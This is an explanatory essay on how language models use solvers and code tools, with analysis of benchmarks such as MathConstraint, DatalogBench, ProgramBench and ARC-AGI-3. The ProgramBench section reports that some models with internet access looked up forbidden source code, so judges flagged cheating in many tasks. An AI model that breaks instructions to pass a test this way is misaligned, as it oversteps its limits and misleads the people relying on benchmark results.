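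| A and B differ | $\lnot A_r \lor \lnot B_r$ and $\lnot A_b \lor \lnot B_b$ | 2 |
| B and C differ | $\lnot B_r \lor \lnot C_r$ and $\lnot B_b \lor \lnot C_b$ | 2 |
| C and D differ | $\lnot C_r \lor \lnot D_r$ and $\lnot C_b \lor \lnot D_b$ | 2 |

4. **Run the solver.** Suppose it starts by guessing that $A_r$ is true. The clauses then force $A_b$ and $B_r$ to be false, so $B_b$ must be true, which makes C red and D blue. One guess settles all eight variables.
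5. **Check and translate the result.** The true variables are $A_r$, $B_b$, $C_r$ and $D_b$, so the answer is red, blue, red, blue.

The person who coloured the points in the order A, D, B, C reached a dead end because they chose a colour for D before working out what A's colour implied. A solver works out the forced values before it guesses again. If a guess makes a clause impossible to satisfy, the solver goes back, and modern solvers also add a clause that rules out the combination of values that caused the conflict.

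A network with n points, m links and k colours needs nk variables and

$$n + \frac{nk(k-1)}{2} + mk$$

clauses. With 20 points, 40 links and three colours, that is 60 variables and 200 clauses. A model doesn't have to write them one by one, because a program with a few loops can generate them from the list of links. It does have to get that list right.

### One missing link

Suppose the model overlooks the link B-C and writes only 12 clauses. Four colourings satisfy these clauses, and two of them give B and C the same colour. The solver may return red, blue, blue, red and report success. That colouring satisfies the 12 clauses but doesn't solve the puzzle, because B and C are both blue.

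Omitting a link can only make false solutions look valid, but inventing one can make a solvable puzzle look impossible, as happened with DeepSeek-R1. Even a perfect solver wouldn't prevent this if it were given the invented link.

A wrong colouring is easy to catch by comparing it with the links in the original puzzle. A check that reuses the program's own list of links will miss any link the list left out. Neither check works when the program wrongly reports that the puzzle is impossible, because there is no colouring to compare. Some solvers can output a proof that no solution exists, and another program can verify it, but the proof only covers the clauses that the model wrote.

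### SearchBench and the trouble with early code

Older models often couldn't write a working search program. *Navigating the Labyrinth* (Borazjanizadeh, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) tested them on SearchBench, a set of 1,107 problems of 11 types. The problems change the rules of familiar puzzles so that models can't just recall a solution. In one, the model must choose coins that add up to 229 with the least tax, and each new coin must be odd or even depending on whether it is larger or smaller than the last.

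| Model and method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, in text with worked examples | 1.4% |
| o1-preview, in text | 18.6% |
| GPT-4, writing a program | 11.7% |
| GPT-4, writing a search program in two stages, with retries | 57.1% |

Asking GPT-4 for code helped only a little at first. Showing it four example programs that solved other problems with A\* added about five percentage points. A\* is a search method that always explores the option with the lowest sum of distance so far and estimated distance to the goal. The large gain came when GPT-4 first wrote a general search for the type of problem, then separate code to load the numbers of the particular problem. GPT-4 had to rewrite any program that crashed or returned the wrong type of output.

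These tests never checked whether the answer was correct, so part of the gain came from discarding broken programs. GPT-4 also made mistakes that the tests couldn't catch. A correct A\* program finds an optimal solution, but only 28.6% of GPT-4's answers were optimal, which was half of the answers that reached the goal. On pathfinding problems, GPT-4 did better with no A\* examples, because it then usually chose a simpler search, which gave it fewer chances to make mistakes.

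### Twelve models with and without tools

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, May 2026) reports a much larger comparison. Its main set has 329 problems of 39 types, including graph colouring, Sudoku, and scheduling golfers so that no two play together twice. A reference solver had found that 228 have a solution and 101 don't. Models had to give a solution or state that none exists, and a program checked the solutions.

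Each of the 12 models attempted every problem once without tools and once with them. The tools let a model run Python programs, with general solvers installed, for up to 60 seconds per call. A model could use at most eight rounds of tool calls, but wasn't told about that limit.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Solvable problems only | With tools, finished within four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
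| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% | 62% → 75% | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% | 45% → 73% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% | 46% → 70% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% | 19% → 66% | 33.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 66.6% | 43% → 56% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 47.4% | 66.3% | 43% → 61% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9% | 62.3% | 18% → 54% | 28.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.9% | 59.9% | 36% → 57% | 28.9% |
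| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% | 40% → 41% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.0% | 36.5% | 29% → 42% | 23.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.5% | 36.5% | 15% → 21% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5% | 31.9% | 1% → 4% | 31.9% |

Pati and colleagues report an average gain of 28 points for the six models they class as frontier (GPT-5.5, Grok and the Claude and Gemini models). Across all 12 models, the average rose from 39% to 59%.

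Tools could also save money. With them, GPT-5.5 went from 9,100 tokens per problem to about 4,000, and its average cost fell from $0.28 to $0.15. But Sonnet's cost rose from $0.07 to $0.17.

The programs often contained no solver. The code tried possibilities with plain loops in 60% of Sonnet's calls and 47% of GPT-5.5's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used a satisfiability or similar solver in 58% of its calls. The gains therefore come from running code in general, and the study doesn't show how much a solver adds over a search program the model writes itself.

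### Saying that a solution exists

Without tools, Sonnet was right about whether a solution existed on 72.0% of the problems, but the checker accepted only 18.5% of its answers. This difference, which Pati and colleagues call the witness gap, was 53.5 percentage points for Sonnet and 12.2 for GPT-5.5. They conclude that deciding whether a solution exists is easier for models than constructing one.

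Sonnet's gap is weak evidence for that, because a model that called every problem solvable would be right 69.3% of the time. Sonnet came close to doing so, and recognised only 17 of the 101 impossible problems. A small gap isn't always a good sign either. Kimi K2.6's gap was only seven points, but about half of its answers hit the length limit before it gave a verdict.

With tools, the gap shrank to 21 points for Sonnet but stayed at about 13 for GPT-5.5. The checker may account for part of the remaining gap. The main set has 22 colouring problems, 18 of which have a solution. Eight models with tools correctly judged whether each one could be solved. The checker accepted their answers to the four unsolvable problems, where "impossible" was enough, but only one to three of each model's 18 colourings.

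It would be strange for eight models to determine that a network can be coloured and then nearly always submit an invalid colouring. Overlooking links could make their colourings invalid, but the models would then probably have judged some of the impossible networks colourable too. GPT-5.5 had more answers accepted without tools (nine) than with them (seven).

In one example from the easier set that Pati and colleagues also released, the checker rejected a correct answer because of its format. The problem asked for a list of two integers, and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a valid list, but the checker required each value to be labelled with its variable name. Colouring problems account for 15 of the 44 solutions that the checker rejected from GPT-5.5 with tools. If any correct colourings were also rejected for their format, GPT-5.5's 80.9% is too low.

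An answer of "impossible" is accepted without any evidence, even though a search can find nothing because of a bug. DeepSeek V4 Flash had stronger evidence on one problem, which asked for two copies of each number from 1 to 6 in a row, with exactly v numbers between the two copies of v. After its search found nothing, it recalled a theorem that such a row exists only if the largest number leaves a remainder of 0 or 3 when divided by 4. Six leaves a remainder of 2, so no such row exists. The theorem doesn't depend on the program, so it checks the search result independently.

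### How much of the gain comes from tools

Sonnet's 52-point gain is the largest in the study, but Sonnet ran without extended thinking. Opus could use up to 8,000 tokens of thinking, and GPT-5.5 and several others ran at high effort. Pati and colleagues plausibly suggest that tools can partly replace reasoning. To measure how much tools add to Sonnet at its best, they would have to run it with thinking on, both with and without tools.

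The length limit also favoured tools. Without tools, the 16,384-token limit cut off 128 of Opus's 329 answers and 55 of GPT-5.5's. With tools, it cut off only four of Opus's and ten of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 solved only 46 more problems with tools, so a higher limit might have closed much of the gap. The limit doesn't seem to have applied equally to every model, because Qwen3.6 Plus averaged about 52,000 tokens per problem without tools.

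Pati and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of the six frontier models had failed. This keeps the test difficult, but it makes the scores a poor estimate of how models do on such problems in general. It also puts those six at a disadvantage against the other models, whose failures played no part in the selection. If the failures came from runs without tools, some were probably bad luck, and the filter would exaggerate how much tools help.

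Scores had much less room to rise on the easier set of 266 problems. With tools, GPT-5.5 went from 87.6% to 91.7% and Sonnet from 75.2% to 89.8%.

A model that answered "impossible" every time would score 30.7% on the main set. Without tools, Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama all scored lower. Llama rose from 8.5% to 31.9% with tools, but it had mostly switched to answering "impossible", getting 96% of the impossible problems right and only 4% of the solvable ones.

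### When tools made results worse

The same guessing explains why gpt-oss-120b's score fell from 39.5% to 36.5% with tools, even though it found more solutions. Without tools, it labelled most problems impossible, including 96 of the 101 that were, and solved only 34 of the other 228. With tools, it solved 48 of the 228 but correctly labelled only 72 of the impossible ones.

Tools helped the two DeepSeek models slightly on the main set but hurt them on the easier one, where V4 Pro fell from 82.7% to 71.8% and V4 Flash from 74.4% to 71.4%. The losses came from problems that require a network with certain properties, such as ten points with no loop shorter than five links. V4 Pro solved 95% of these in text and 77% with tools, while V4 Flash fell from 86% to 68%.

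Many networks usually satisfy such a request, so a model can often build one without tools. Describing "no short loops" to a solver is probably harder than drawing a network without any. On the main set, V4 Pro also ran out of rounds on 57 problems and gave an unreadable answer on 27, while V4 Flash ran out of rounds on 44 and gave an unreadable answer on 36. A model can ignore its tools, but these two seem to have used them on problems they could have solved without them.

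### Fewer rounds

For the last column of the table, Pati and colleagues replayed the recorded runs and counted only answers the models had reached within four rounds. Sonnet's score fell by 37 points, and GPT-5.5's fell to 63.2%, lower than its score without tools. The models seldom solved a problem with a single program, and used several rounds to write, debug and rerun code.

The replay overstates the loss, because a model that knew it had four rounds could skip some exploration and answer sooner. Pati and colleagues therefore describe these scores as a lower bound. Still, a score with tools is hard to interpret without knowing how many rounds the model had.

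### Where weaker models break down

Solvers also accept languages other than satisfiability. In answer set programming, a programmer writes general rules, and a solver works out which facts can hold together under them. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei, 2026) tests whether models can write such programs from scratch.

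The programs had to answer questions about pictures and videos, such as whether a frisbee is yellow. The researchers had already turned the scenes and questions into facts like "object 2718 has the colour yellow", so the models didn't have to look at anything. Each model started with an empty file and had an hour to write rules that would answer any question in the set. It could run the solver on 100 training examples. The researchers then tested the rules on 200 new questions and repeated the whole process three times. The table shows average accuracy.

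| Model | Artificial scenes | Photographs | Videos of collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 97.5% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 41.8% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 85.0% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.2% | 85.0% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.7% | 0% | 0.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 0% | 0% |
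| gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the photographs, the three best models beat a set of rules written by people, which scored 77.5%.

The weakest models mostly failed before their understanding of the rules could matter. gpt-oss-20b didn't write its tool calls in the required format, and gpt-oss-120b's sessions ended after one or two calls. Qwen3.5-9B could make calls, but only 7 of its 19 programs had valid syntax. If a model never managed to run the solver, its score of zero is very weak evidence that it couldn't have described the problem correctly. The zero may even come from a mismatch between the model and the harness. In MathConstraint, gpt-oss-120b likewise used the tool for submitting answers on only 4 of 329 problems.

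The strong models' programs always had valid syntax. Nearly all of Sonnet's and Opus's remaining errors were wrong answers from programs that ran, the kind a missing link produces. GPT-5's rules for the photographs usually produced no answer.

DeepSeek V4 Pro did far better here than it did with tools in MathConstraint, but the tasks and conditions were very different. Here it had an hour instead of eight rounds, and the training examples came with correct answers, so it could find out when a rule was wrong. Someone who asks a model to solve a single new puzzle can't give it that kind of feedback.

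### The argument from token budgets

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give a formal argument that tools extend what a model can do. Their first theorem concerns a problem whose answer includes the output of a random function, a string of m bits that nobody can predict without running the function. A model with access to the function can look the string up. A model without it has to guess, so for any correct answer y,

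$$q_{\text{text}}(y) = 2^{-m}\,p_{\text{tool}}(y)$$

where $p_{\text{tool}}(y)$ and $q_{\text{text}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the model produces y with and without the tool. With 20 bits, the model without the tool is about a million times less likely to succeed.

The proof is correct for such a function but has little to do with puzzles. Everything needed to colour a network is in the prompt, so a model can work out the answer without a tool if it has enough steps.

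Their second theorem is about the number of steps. Suppose a model has B tokens to cover the prompt, its own writing and everything that passes to and from the tool. Carrying out an algorithm in text takes more tokens as the problem grows, while a program with a loop stays the same length whether it checks ten numbers or ten million. So for any B, there is a problem size beyond which the written-out steps no longer fit but the program still does.

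The argument depends on three assumptions, and the first is that the program and its data stay short. This holds for a loop over the numbers up to n. But a colouring puzzle takes more tokens to hand over as its network grows, because the links have to appear in the prompt and usually again in the code. The model still avoids writing out the search. If a search takes 50,000 steps at 20 tokens each, writing it out takes a million tokens, while a program with a list of 200 links might need two or three thousand.

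Lin and Xu also assume that a model with tools can do everything it could do without them, because it can choose not to call them. The assumption holds for what the model is capable of, but the DeepSeek results show that a model with tools doesn't always do what it could do without them.

The theorem's third assumption is that only tokens count toward the budget. It sets no limit on running time, so a program that would take a thousand years to run still fits.

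Lin and Xu trained the small open model Qwen3-8B to use Python and gave it 256 attempts at each of 512 difficult maths problems. Of these problems, 15.4% were solved only by the version with Python, and 1.8% only by the text-only version. The text-only version seems not to have had the same extra training, so tools may not account for the entire difference.

### When the solver gets stuck

Running time matters because satisfiability, like graph colouring, is NP-complete. In MathConstraint, the reference solver needed 2.5 seconds for a typical problem in the main set, but more than ten minutes for the slowest 1%. The models' programs had to stop after 60 seconds. Pati and colleagues dropped any problem that the reference solver couldn't finish in an hour, so the benchmark leaves out problems where handing the search to a solver would fail for everyone.

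Within that range, the solver's running time barely predicted how often models with tools got a problem right (correlation −0.14). Writing the right program seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of the search.

The way a model describes a puzzle also affects how long the solver takes. In a colouring puzzle with ten colours, every valid colouring has about 3.6 million versions that differ only in which colour has which name. Unless the description rules out these duplicates, the solver can spend a long time rejecting the same failed colouring with the colours renamed.

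If 11 points all link to one another, linked points must have different colours, and only ten colours are available, a person can see at once that two points would have to share a colour. This is known as the pigeonhole problem. It is hard for many ordinary solvers because they reason by combining clauses and don't count. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that the shortest proof of this kind grows exponentially with the number of points. MathConstraint's easier set includes 12 pigeonhole problems, and all 12 models answered every one correctly without tools.

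## Writing a program that matches given examples or behaviour

A model that hands a puzzle to a solver has the complete rules in its prompt, but in some programming tasks the model has to work out the rules first. Researchers use "program synthesis" for at least three tasks, which differ mainly in the information the model receives.

| Task | What the model receives | What it has to find |
|---|---|---|
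| Coding from a description | A clear statement of what the program should do | Code that does it |
| Inferring a program from examples | A fixed set of inputs and their outputs | The rule behind the examples, and code for it |
| Rebuilding a program | A working program that it can run but not read | Inputs worth trying, the rules behind the results, and code for them |

Coding from a description can be hard, but the description states what the program should do. When a model is given only examples or behaviour to match, it also has to work out what the program should do, by guessing a rule, checking it against the evidence and dropping it if it doesn't fit.

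### Three rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a program turns the list 3, 1, 2 into 3 and the list 5, 4 into 5. At least three simple rules fit both examples. The last two columns are hidden tests, whose correct outputs are 7 and 8.

| Rule | 3, 1, 2 | 5, 4 | 2, 7, 4 | 6, 1, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the first number | 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Give the largest odd number | 3 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Give the largest number | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

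Only the last rule passes both hidden tests. Someone who has only the two examples can't know that, however well they write code, and has to guess by choosing the rule that seems most natural.

Being able to run the program helps, because you can choose which inputs to try. The list 2, 7, 4 would rule out only the first rule, but 6, 1, 8 separates all three. Rebuilding a program therefore involves a second search, for informative inputs. That search can miss some of the program's behaviour. If the program prints a special message when the list is empty, no number of non-empty lists will reveal it.

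### Guessing programs for ARC puzzles

The ARC-AGI puzzles are a well-known test of inferring a rule from examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The player has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt used GPT-4o to guide a program search on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test. The model wrote about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle, each a guess at the rule. Ordinary software ran the programs on the example grids, kept those that reproduced every example, and took a vote among their outputs to choose the answer for the new grid. This method solved about half of the public test puzzles.

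Exact checking makes a search useful even when the model is usually wrong. If one program in 1,000 is correct and the guesses are independent, 8,000 guesses will include a correct one more than 99.9% of the time. On the puzzles that the search missed, correct programs must usually have been much rarer than that, or wrong programs that fit the examples won the vote. The check can't filter out those wrong programs, since all three rules in the table above would pass it.

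ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, often combines several rules in one puzzle, which makes this kind of sampling much less effective. If a model guesses each of two rules correctly once in 1,000 tries, only one program in a million gets both right, and 8,000 guesses have less than a 1% chance of including a correct program. A model needs far fewer guesses if reasoning improves its first ones.

### A question in words or a table of facts

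How much of the difficulty comes from having only examples? DatalogBench gives a partial answer. Datalog is a programming language for rules that derive new facts from known ones. For instance, two rules can define which towns someone can reach by road:

1. You can reach Y from X if a road leads from X to Y.
2. You can reach Z from X if a road leads from X to some town Y and you can reach Z from Y.

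The second rule covers routes of any length because it is recursive, meaning that it refers to the relation it defines. Suppose the only example has roads from A to B and from B to C, and lists A–B, B–C and A–C as reachable. A program that looks only for routes of one or two roads also fits this example, but it will fail on a hidden map with three roads in a row. Adding "by any number of roads" to the question removes the ambiguity.

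*DATALOGBENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 136 tasks of this kind. Each prompt contained a question in words and the names and types of the data tables. The researchers ran each program on hidden data and counted it as correct only if every output matched. The models averaged 52.9% with no example, and about seven points more with one. The best result was 75.7%, from Claude Opus 5.

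Symbolic synthesizers, which search systematically for rules that fit given examples, solved at most 36.0%, even under a protocol that favoured them, but they were not given the question. The comparison shows that a language model with a description does better than a search program with examples. That is useful to someone who can describe what they want, but it doesn't show which is better at inferring rules from examples. Testing that would require giving the language models the examples without the question.

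They also tested two coding agents, which could use files and a terminal but not the web. After each of up to four turns, the harness ran the agent's program on one demonstration data set and returned either the compiler's error message or a sample of the wrong results. The counts below are averages over three runs of the 136 tasks.

| System | Correct | Programs that didn't compile | Programs that ran but gave wrong results |
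|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol, one answer | 53.2% | 35.0 | 28.7 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol in Codex | 83.1% | 0.3 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, one answer | 64.2% | 19.7 | 29.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 86.8% | 0.3 | 17.0 |

Feedback almost eliminated the programs that didn't compile, many of which used a helper table without declaring it. It helped less with programs that compiled but were wrong. Most of the remaining errors were in recursive tasks, where a program can work on short chains of facts but fail on longer ones.

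The feedback also created a version of the three-rules problem. In each run, about 130 of an agent's programs matched the demonstration data exactly, but 15 to 17 of those failed on the hidden data. An agent that stops once its program fits the one case it can see will therefore be wrong about one time in eight on this benchmark.

### Rebuilding 200 real programs

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026) tested the third task on 200 real open-source programs that run in a terminal, from small utilities to FFmpeg, which converts audio and video, and SQLite, a widely used database. For each one, the model received the documentation and the compiled program, which it could run but not read. It had to write source code, in any language, that behaved the same way.

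Hidden tests then ran the new program and compared its output, exit codes and files with the original's. Each program had between 224 and 14,645 tests, with a median of 770. A task counted as resolved only if the new program passed every test, and as almost resolved if it passed at least 95%.

All nine models ran at their makers' default settings in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that lets a model run terminal commands. They had no internet access, and each run could last up to 1,000 steps or six hours. No model fully resolved any task. Three almost resolved at least one, but the other six, including the last two in this table, did not.

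| Model | Almost resolved | Average model calls per task | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 94 | $1.51 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0% | 16 | $0.33 |

A lack of tools can't explain the zero, because the models could compile their code, run it and compare the results with the original as often as they liked. The limits on time and steps also mattered little, since the models ended 98.1% of runs themselves by submitting.

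Some of the models may have submitted too early. GPT 5.4 typically wrote nearly all its code in one go, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it. Sixteen calls are very few for exploring a program with hundreds of tested behaviours. But working longer wasn't enough by itself. Sonnet 4.6 made five times as many calls as Opus 4.7, at seven times the cost, and had fewer "almost resolved" tasks.

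The programs are public, so models might also remember some of the original code. To make such memories less useful, the researchers repeated the test with the models writing in a different language from the original. Both Opus models did worse, but all three GPT models did slightly better, so memory doesn't seem to explain the scores in general.

With internet access, models looked up the source code even though the prompt forbade it. A panel of nine language-model judges flagged cheating in 36% of Sonnet 4.6's tasks and about 20% of Opus 4.6's and Gemini 3 Flash's. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks, so the researchers cut off internet access instead of trying to catch cheating afterwards.

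### Could a model have discovered the tested behaviour?

An agent that could read the original source code wrote the hidden tests. It tracked which lines its tests had run and wrote more tests to reach the rest. This makes the tests thorough, but they also cover behaviour that someone without the code might have no reason to look for.

The essay *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* gives an example from seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences. The tests cover two seqtk subcommands, including kfreq, that the documentation given to the model doesn't mention. The essay compares such features to a backdoor in a program that behaves normally until someone types a secret string. Finding one is possible in principle, but has little to do with programming skill.

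Yang and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They answer that the model can discover any tested behaviour by running the test's command on the original program. They also audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option or subcommand.

The first answer resolves little, because the model needs the name of a command to run it. There are about 11.9 million possible five-letter lowercase names, and the model has no indication that a particular one is worth trying. The seqtk example contradicts the audit, which would otherwise be a good answer. Either the audit missed at least one task or the essay overlooks a mention of the subcommands.

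In an interview for Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), Yang says that people also called an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench, impossible when it came out. Yang adds that ProgramBench tests curiosity as well as coding, since even an excellent programmer will fail without probing enough. That description is fair only when the documentation or the program's output offers some clue.

A reply to the essay raises another problem. In the tasks its author checked, the original program failed many of its own generated tests, including 79 in one task, about a tenth of the total. The benchmark ignores those tests when scoring, so they can't make a correct copy fail, but they suggest that test generation was noisy.

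Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* contains 50 new tasks, made in response to an audit of the original set. Vetto looked for unfair tests, faulty environments and ways to cheat, and removed tests that repeated one another. Repeated tests change how much each behaviour counts. If 40 of 770 tests check the same small feature, a copy that lacks only that feature passes 94.8% and misses the "almost resolved" mark.

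The best evidence that models can do this kind of work comes from MirrorCode, a similar benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, whose designers know that its tasks contain enough information to be solved. On MirrorCode, Claude Opus 4.7, which resolved no tasks in ProgramBench, rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. The median program in ProgramBench has 8,635 lines. This shows that the model can rebuild a program of that size, but the two benchmarks differ in other ways, so it doesn't prove that unfair tests caused its zero score on ProgramBench.

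### One failed test in 770

A copy counts as resolved only if it passes every test, so one that passes 769 of 770 is scored the same as one that passes none. Small chances of error add up, as they do across the cells of a Sudoku grid. A copy with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each test would pass all 770 only 46% of the time.

The launch results look different at lower thresholds. They cover 1,800 runs, one for each model on each task.

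| Share of tests passed | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| At least 95% | About 14 |
| At least 75% | 207, spread over 88 tasks |

The score is exactly zero because the threshold is strict, but the launch results would still be poor under a looser one. Nearly nine runs in ten failed more than a quarter of the tests. Tests of a few obscure features are unlikely to explain failure on that scale, because a copy can fail 38 tests on a typical task and still count as "almost resolved". Most of the shortfall in May 2026 therefore came from the models and how they ran, even if some tasks were impossible to resolve fully.

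One reason to keep the strict score is that, as Yang and colleagues warn, a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw, and the share of tests passed doesn't reliably show how much of a program works. A database that passes 95% of its tests but occasionally loses data is not 95% as good as the original. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* suggests giving important tests more weight. This would help with both problems, but someone would have to decide which tests are important.

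### From zero to one task in five

The zero score lasted about a week, until Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, announced on 12 May 2026 that GPT-5.5 had resolved the first task at both its high and highest effort settings, using C in one run and Python in the other. The program was cmatrix, a terminal animation that Yang describes as one of the easiest in the set. The next day, Mikhail Doroshenko's *AI Benchmark Digest* listed GPT-5.5 at 0.5% resolved (one task) and 13.5% almost resolved (27 tasks).

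These runs used the same harness as the launch tests, so the harness can't explain the improvement. But the launch models had run at default settings, so higher effort probably contributed. Lieret also compared GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.7 at the same effort setting, and GPT-5.5 did significantly better on every measure, so effort wasn't the only cause.

Copies of the leaderboard from October and November 2026 showed the best models fully resolving about 19% of the 200 programs and almost resolving about 70%. In June, Yang had guessed that a model might fully resolve 80% in a year to a year and a half.

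Some of this rise may come from changes in the test setup rather than better models, if the later runs replaced mini-SWE-agent, changed the limits or allowed internet access. For example, a harness that reminds a model to keep comparing its copy with the original could raise the same model's score. A chart in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* also gives that model a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, so a score listed under its name may belong to the lesser model that took over.

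The dispute about hidden tests matters more now than it did at launch. If one model holds both of the autumn scores, its copies of about 100 programs pass at least 95% of the tests but not all of them. A few undiscoverable behaviours could cause many of those failures, but so could ordinary bugs. Comparing which tests different strong models fail on the same program could help separate the two causes. If the models all fail the same few tests, someone should check whether the documentation or the program gives any hint of the behaviour. Failures that differ between models are more likely to be ordinary bugs.

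## Why chaining tools is easier than searching in text

Compositional tool use means completing a task by chaining tool calls, each using the results of earlier ones. Models have often done this well while scoring near zero on search puzzles, possibly because the two kinds of task leave the model very different work to do.

A model asked to book a flight for a free day next week and tell a colleague about it searches for flights, checks the calendar, books a seat and sends a message. This is easier than working out in text how to colour a network of twenty points with three colours.

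| | Booking the flight with tools | Colouring the network in text |
|---|---|---|
| What holds the current state | The booking system and the calendar, which the model can read again | The model's own text, which contains old colours as well as new ones |
| How soon a mistake shows | Often at the next call, for example as a message that the flight is full | Sometimes many points later, when one has no colour left |
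| Whether earlier choices must be undone | Rarely, and usually only the last one | Often, and not always the most recent one |
| How many orders are possible | 2 of the 24, because the search and the calendar check must both come before the booking, and the message comes last | About 2.4 billion billion, some of which run into dead ends that others avoid |

The model doesn't have to keep track of calendar entries, because it can reopen the calendar and see only the current ones. In a written search, it has to work out from its own earlier text which colours still hold and which it has already tried.

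The table's explanation still needs testing. Ordinary chains like this one may instead be easy because models have been trained on a lot of similar work. A good test would use unfamiliar tasks and change one row of the table at a time. The closest test so far mainly changes the first row.

### The same model with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the ARC puzzles, replaces fixed examples with games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells on each turn and takes one action. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, click on a cell, or undo the last move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

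The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying actions at random lowers it, but reasoning between actions does not. Human testers could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

The designers avoided similarities with existing games, so a model's success is less likely to come from practice. The game stores the current position and shows it on every turn, as a calendar would. But it doesn't show the rules the model has worked out so far, so the model needs some way to keep track of them.

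In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness keeps a text history of what the model saw and wrote, including any notes, and drops the oldest turns when the context is full, as Lencevicius explains in *When the Harness Decides Success* (2026). The other harness, the provider adapter, also sends back the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and summarises old turns instead of dropping them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs (to the nearest thousand dollars).

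| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

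The model did much better at high effort than at low effort when it had only its own notes, but effort hardly mattered with the adapter. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. On games that the model solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

The bottom row suggests that preserved reasoning isn't the whole explanation. The adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% for a model that does no reasoning and so has little to preserve. Unless the no-reasoning setting still allows some hidden reasoning, most of that gain probably came from summarising old turns.

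The launch scores came from other models, so the rise from below 1% reflects better models as well as the choice of harness. The two sets of scores in the table are much better evidence that the harness matters, because they compare the same model on the same games. They provide little evidence about backtracking, because the games and their undo action were the same in both.

The results do show that a strong model can plan in its reasoning. At max effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, so it can't have found its solutions mainly by trying moves in the game. Any long search must have happened in its reasoning, which the score doesn't count.

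### Notation and search programs

Astra's notes were unusually compact. In one game, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way the player is facing. In another, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in a particular order. Notes like the first record the current state, as "the ball is at 3" does in the cup game.

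ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra built tools for each game, including programs that read the board, modelled the rules and searched for moves. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

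A model that can solve these games without code may therefore use code for the search when it has the tools to run it. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human testers had no such tools.

### What the better harness preserved

The adapter changes several things at once, so Lencevicius tested them separately with Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games. The gap between the standard harness and the adapter was 63 percentage points.

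| What the harness did with earlier turns | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Dropped old turns and invited the model to take notes (standard) | 0% |
| Summarised old turns, without inviting notes | 43% |
| Summarised old turns and invited notes | 86% |
| Summarised old turns and sent back earlier reasoning (adapter) | 100% |

Notes and preserved reasoning seem partly interchangeable, since adding either one improves results a lot over summaries alone. The percentages are rough because each comes from one run per game.

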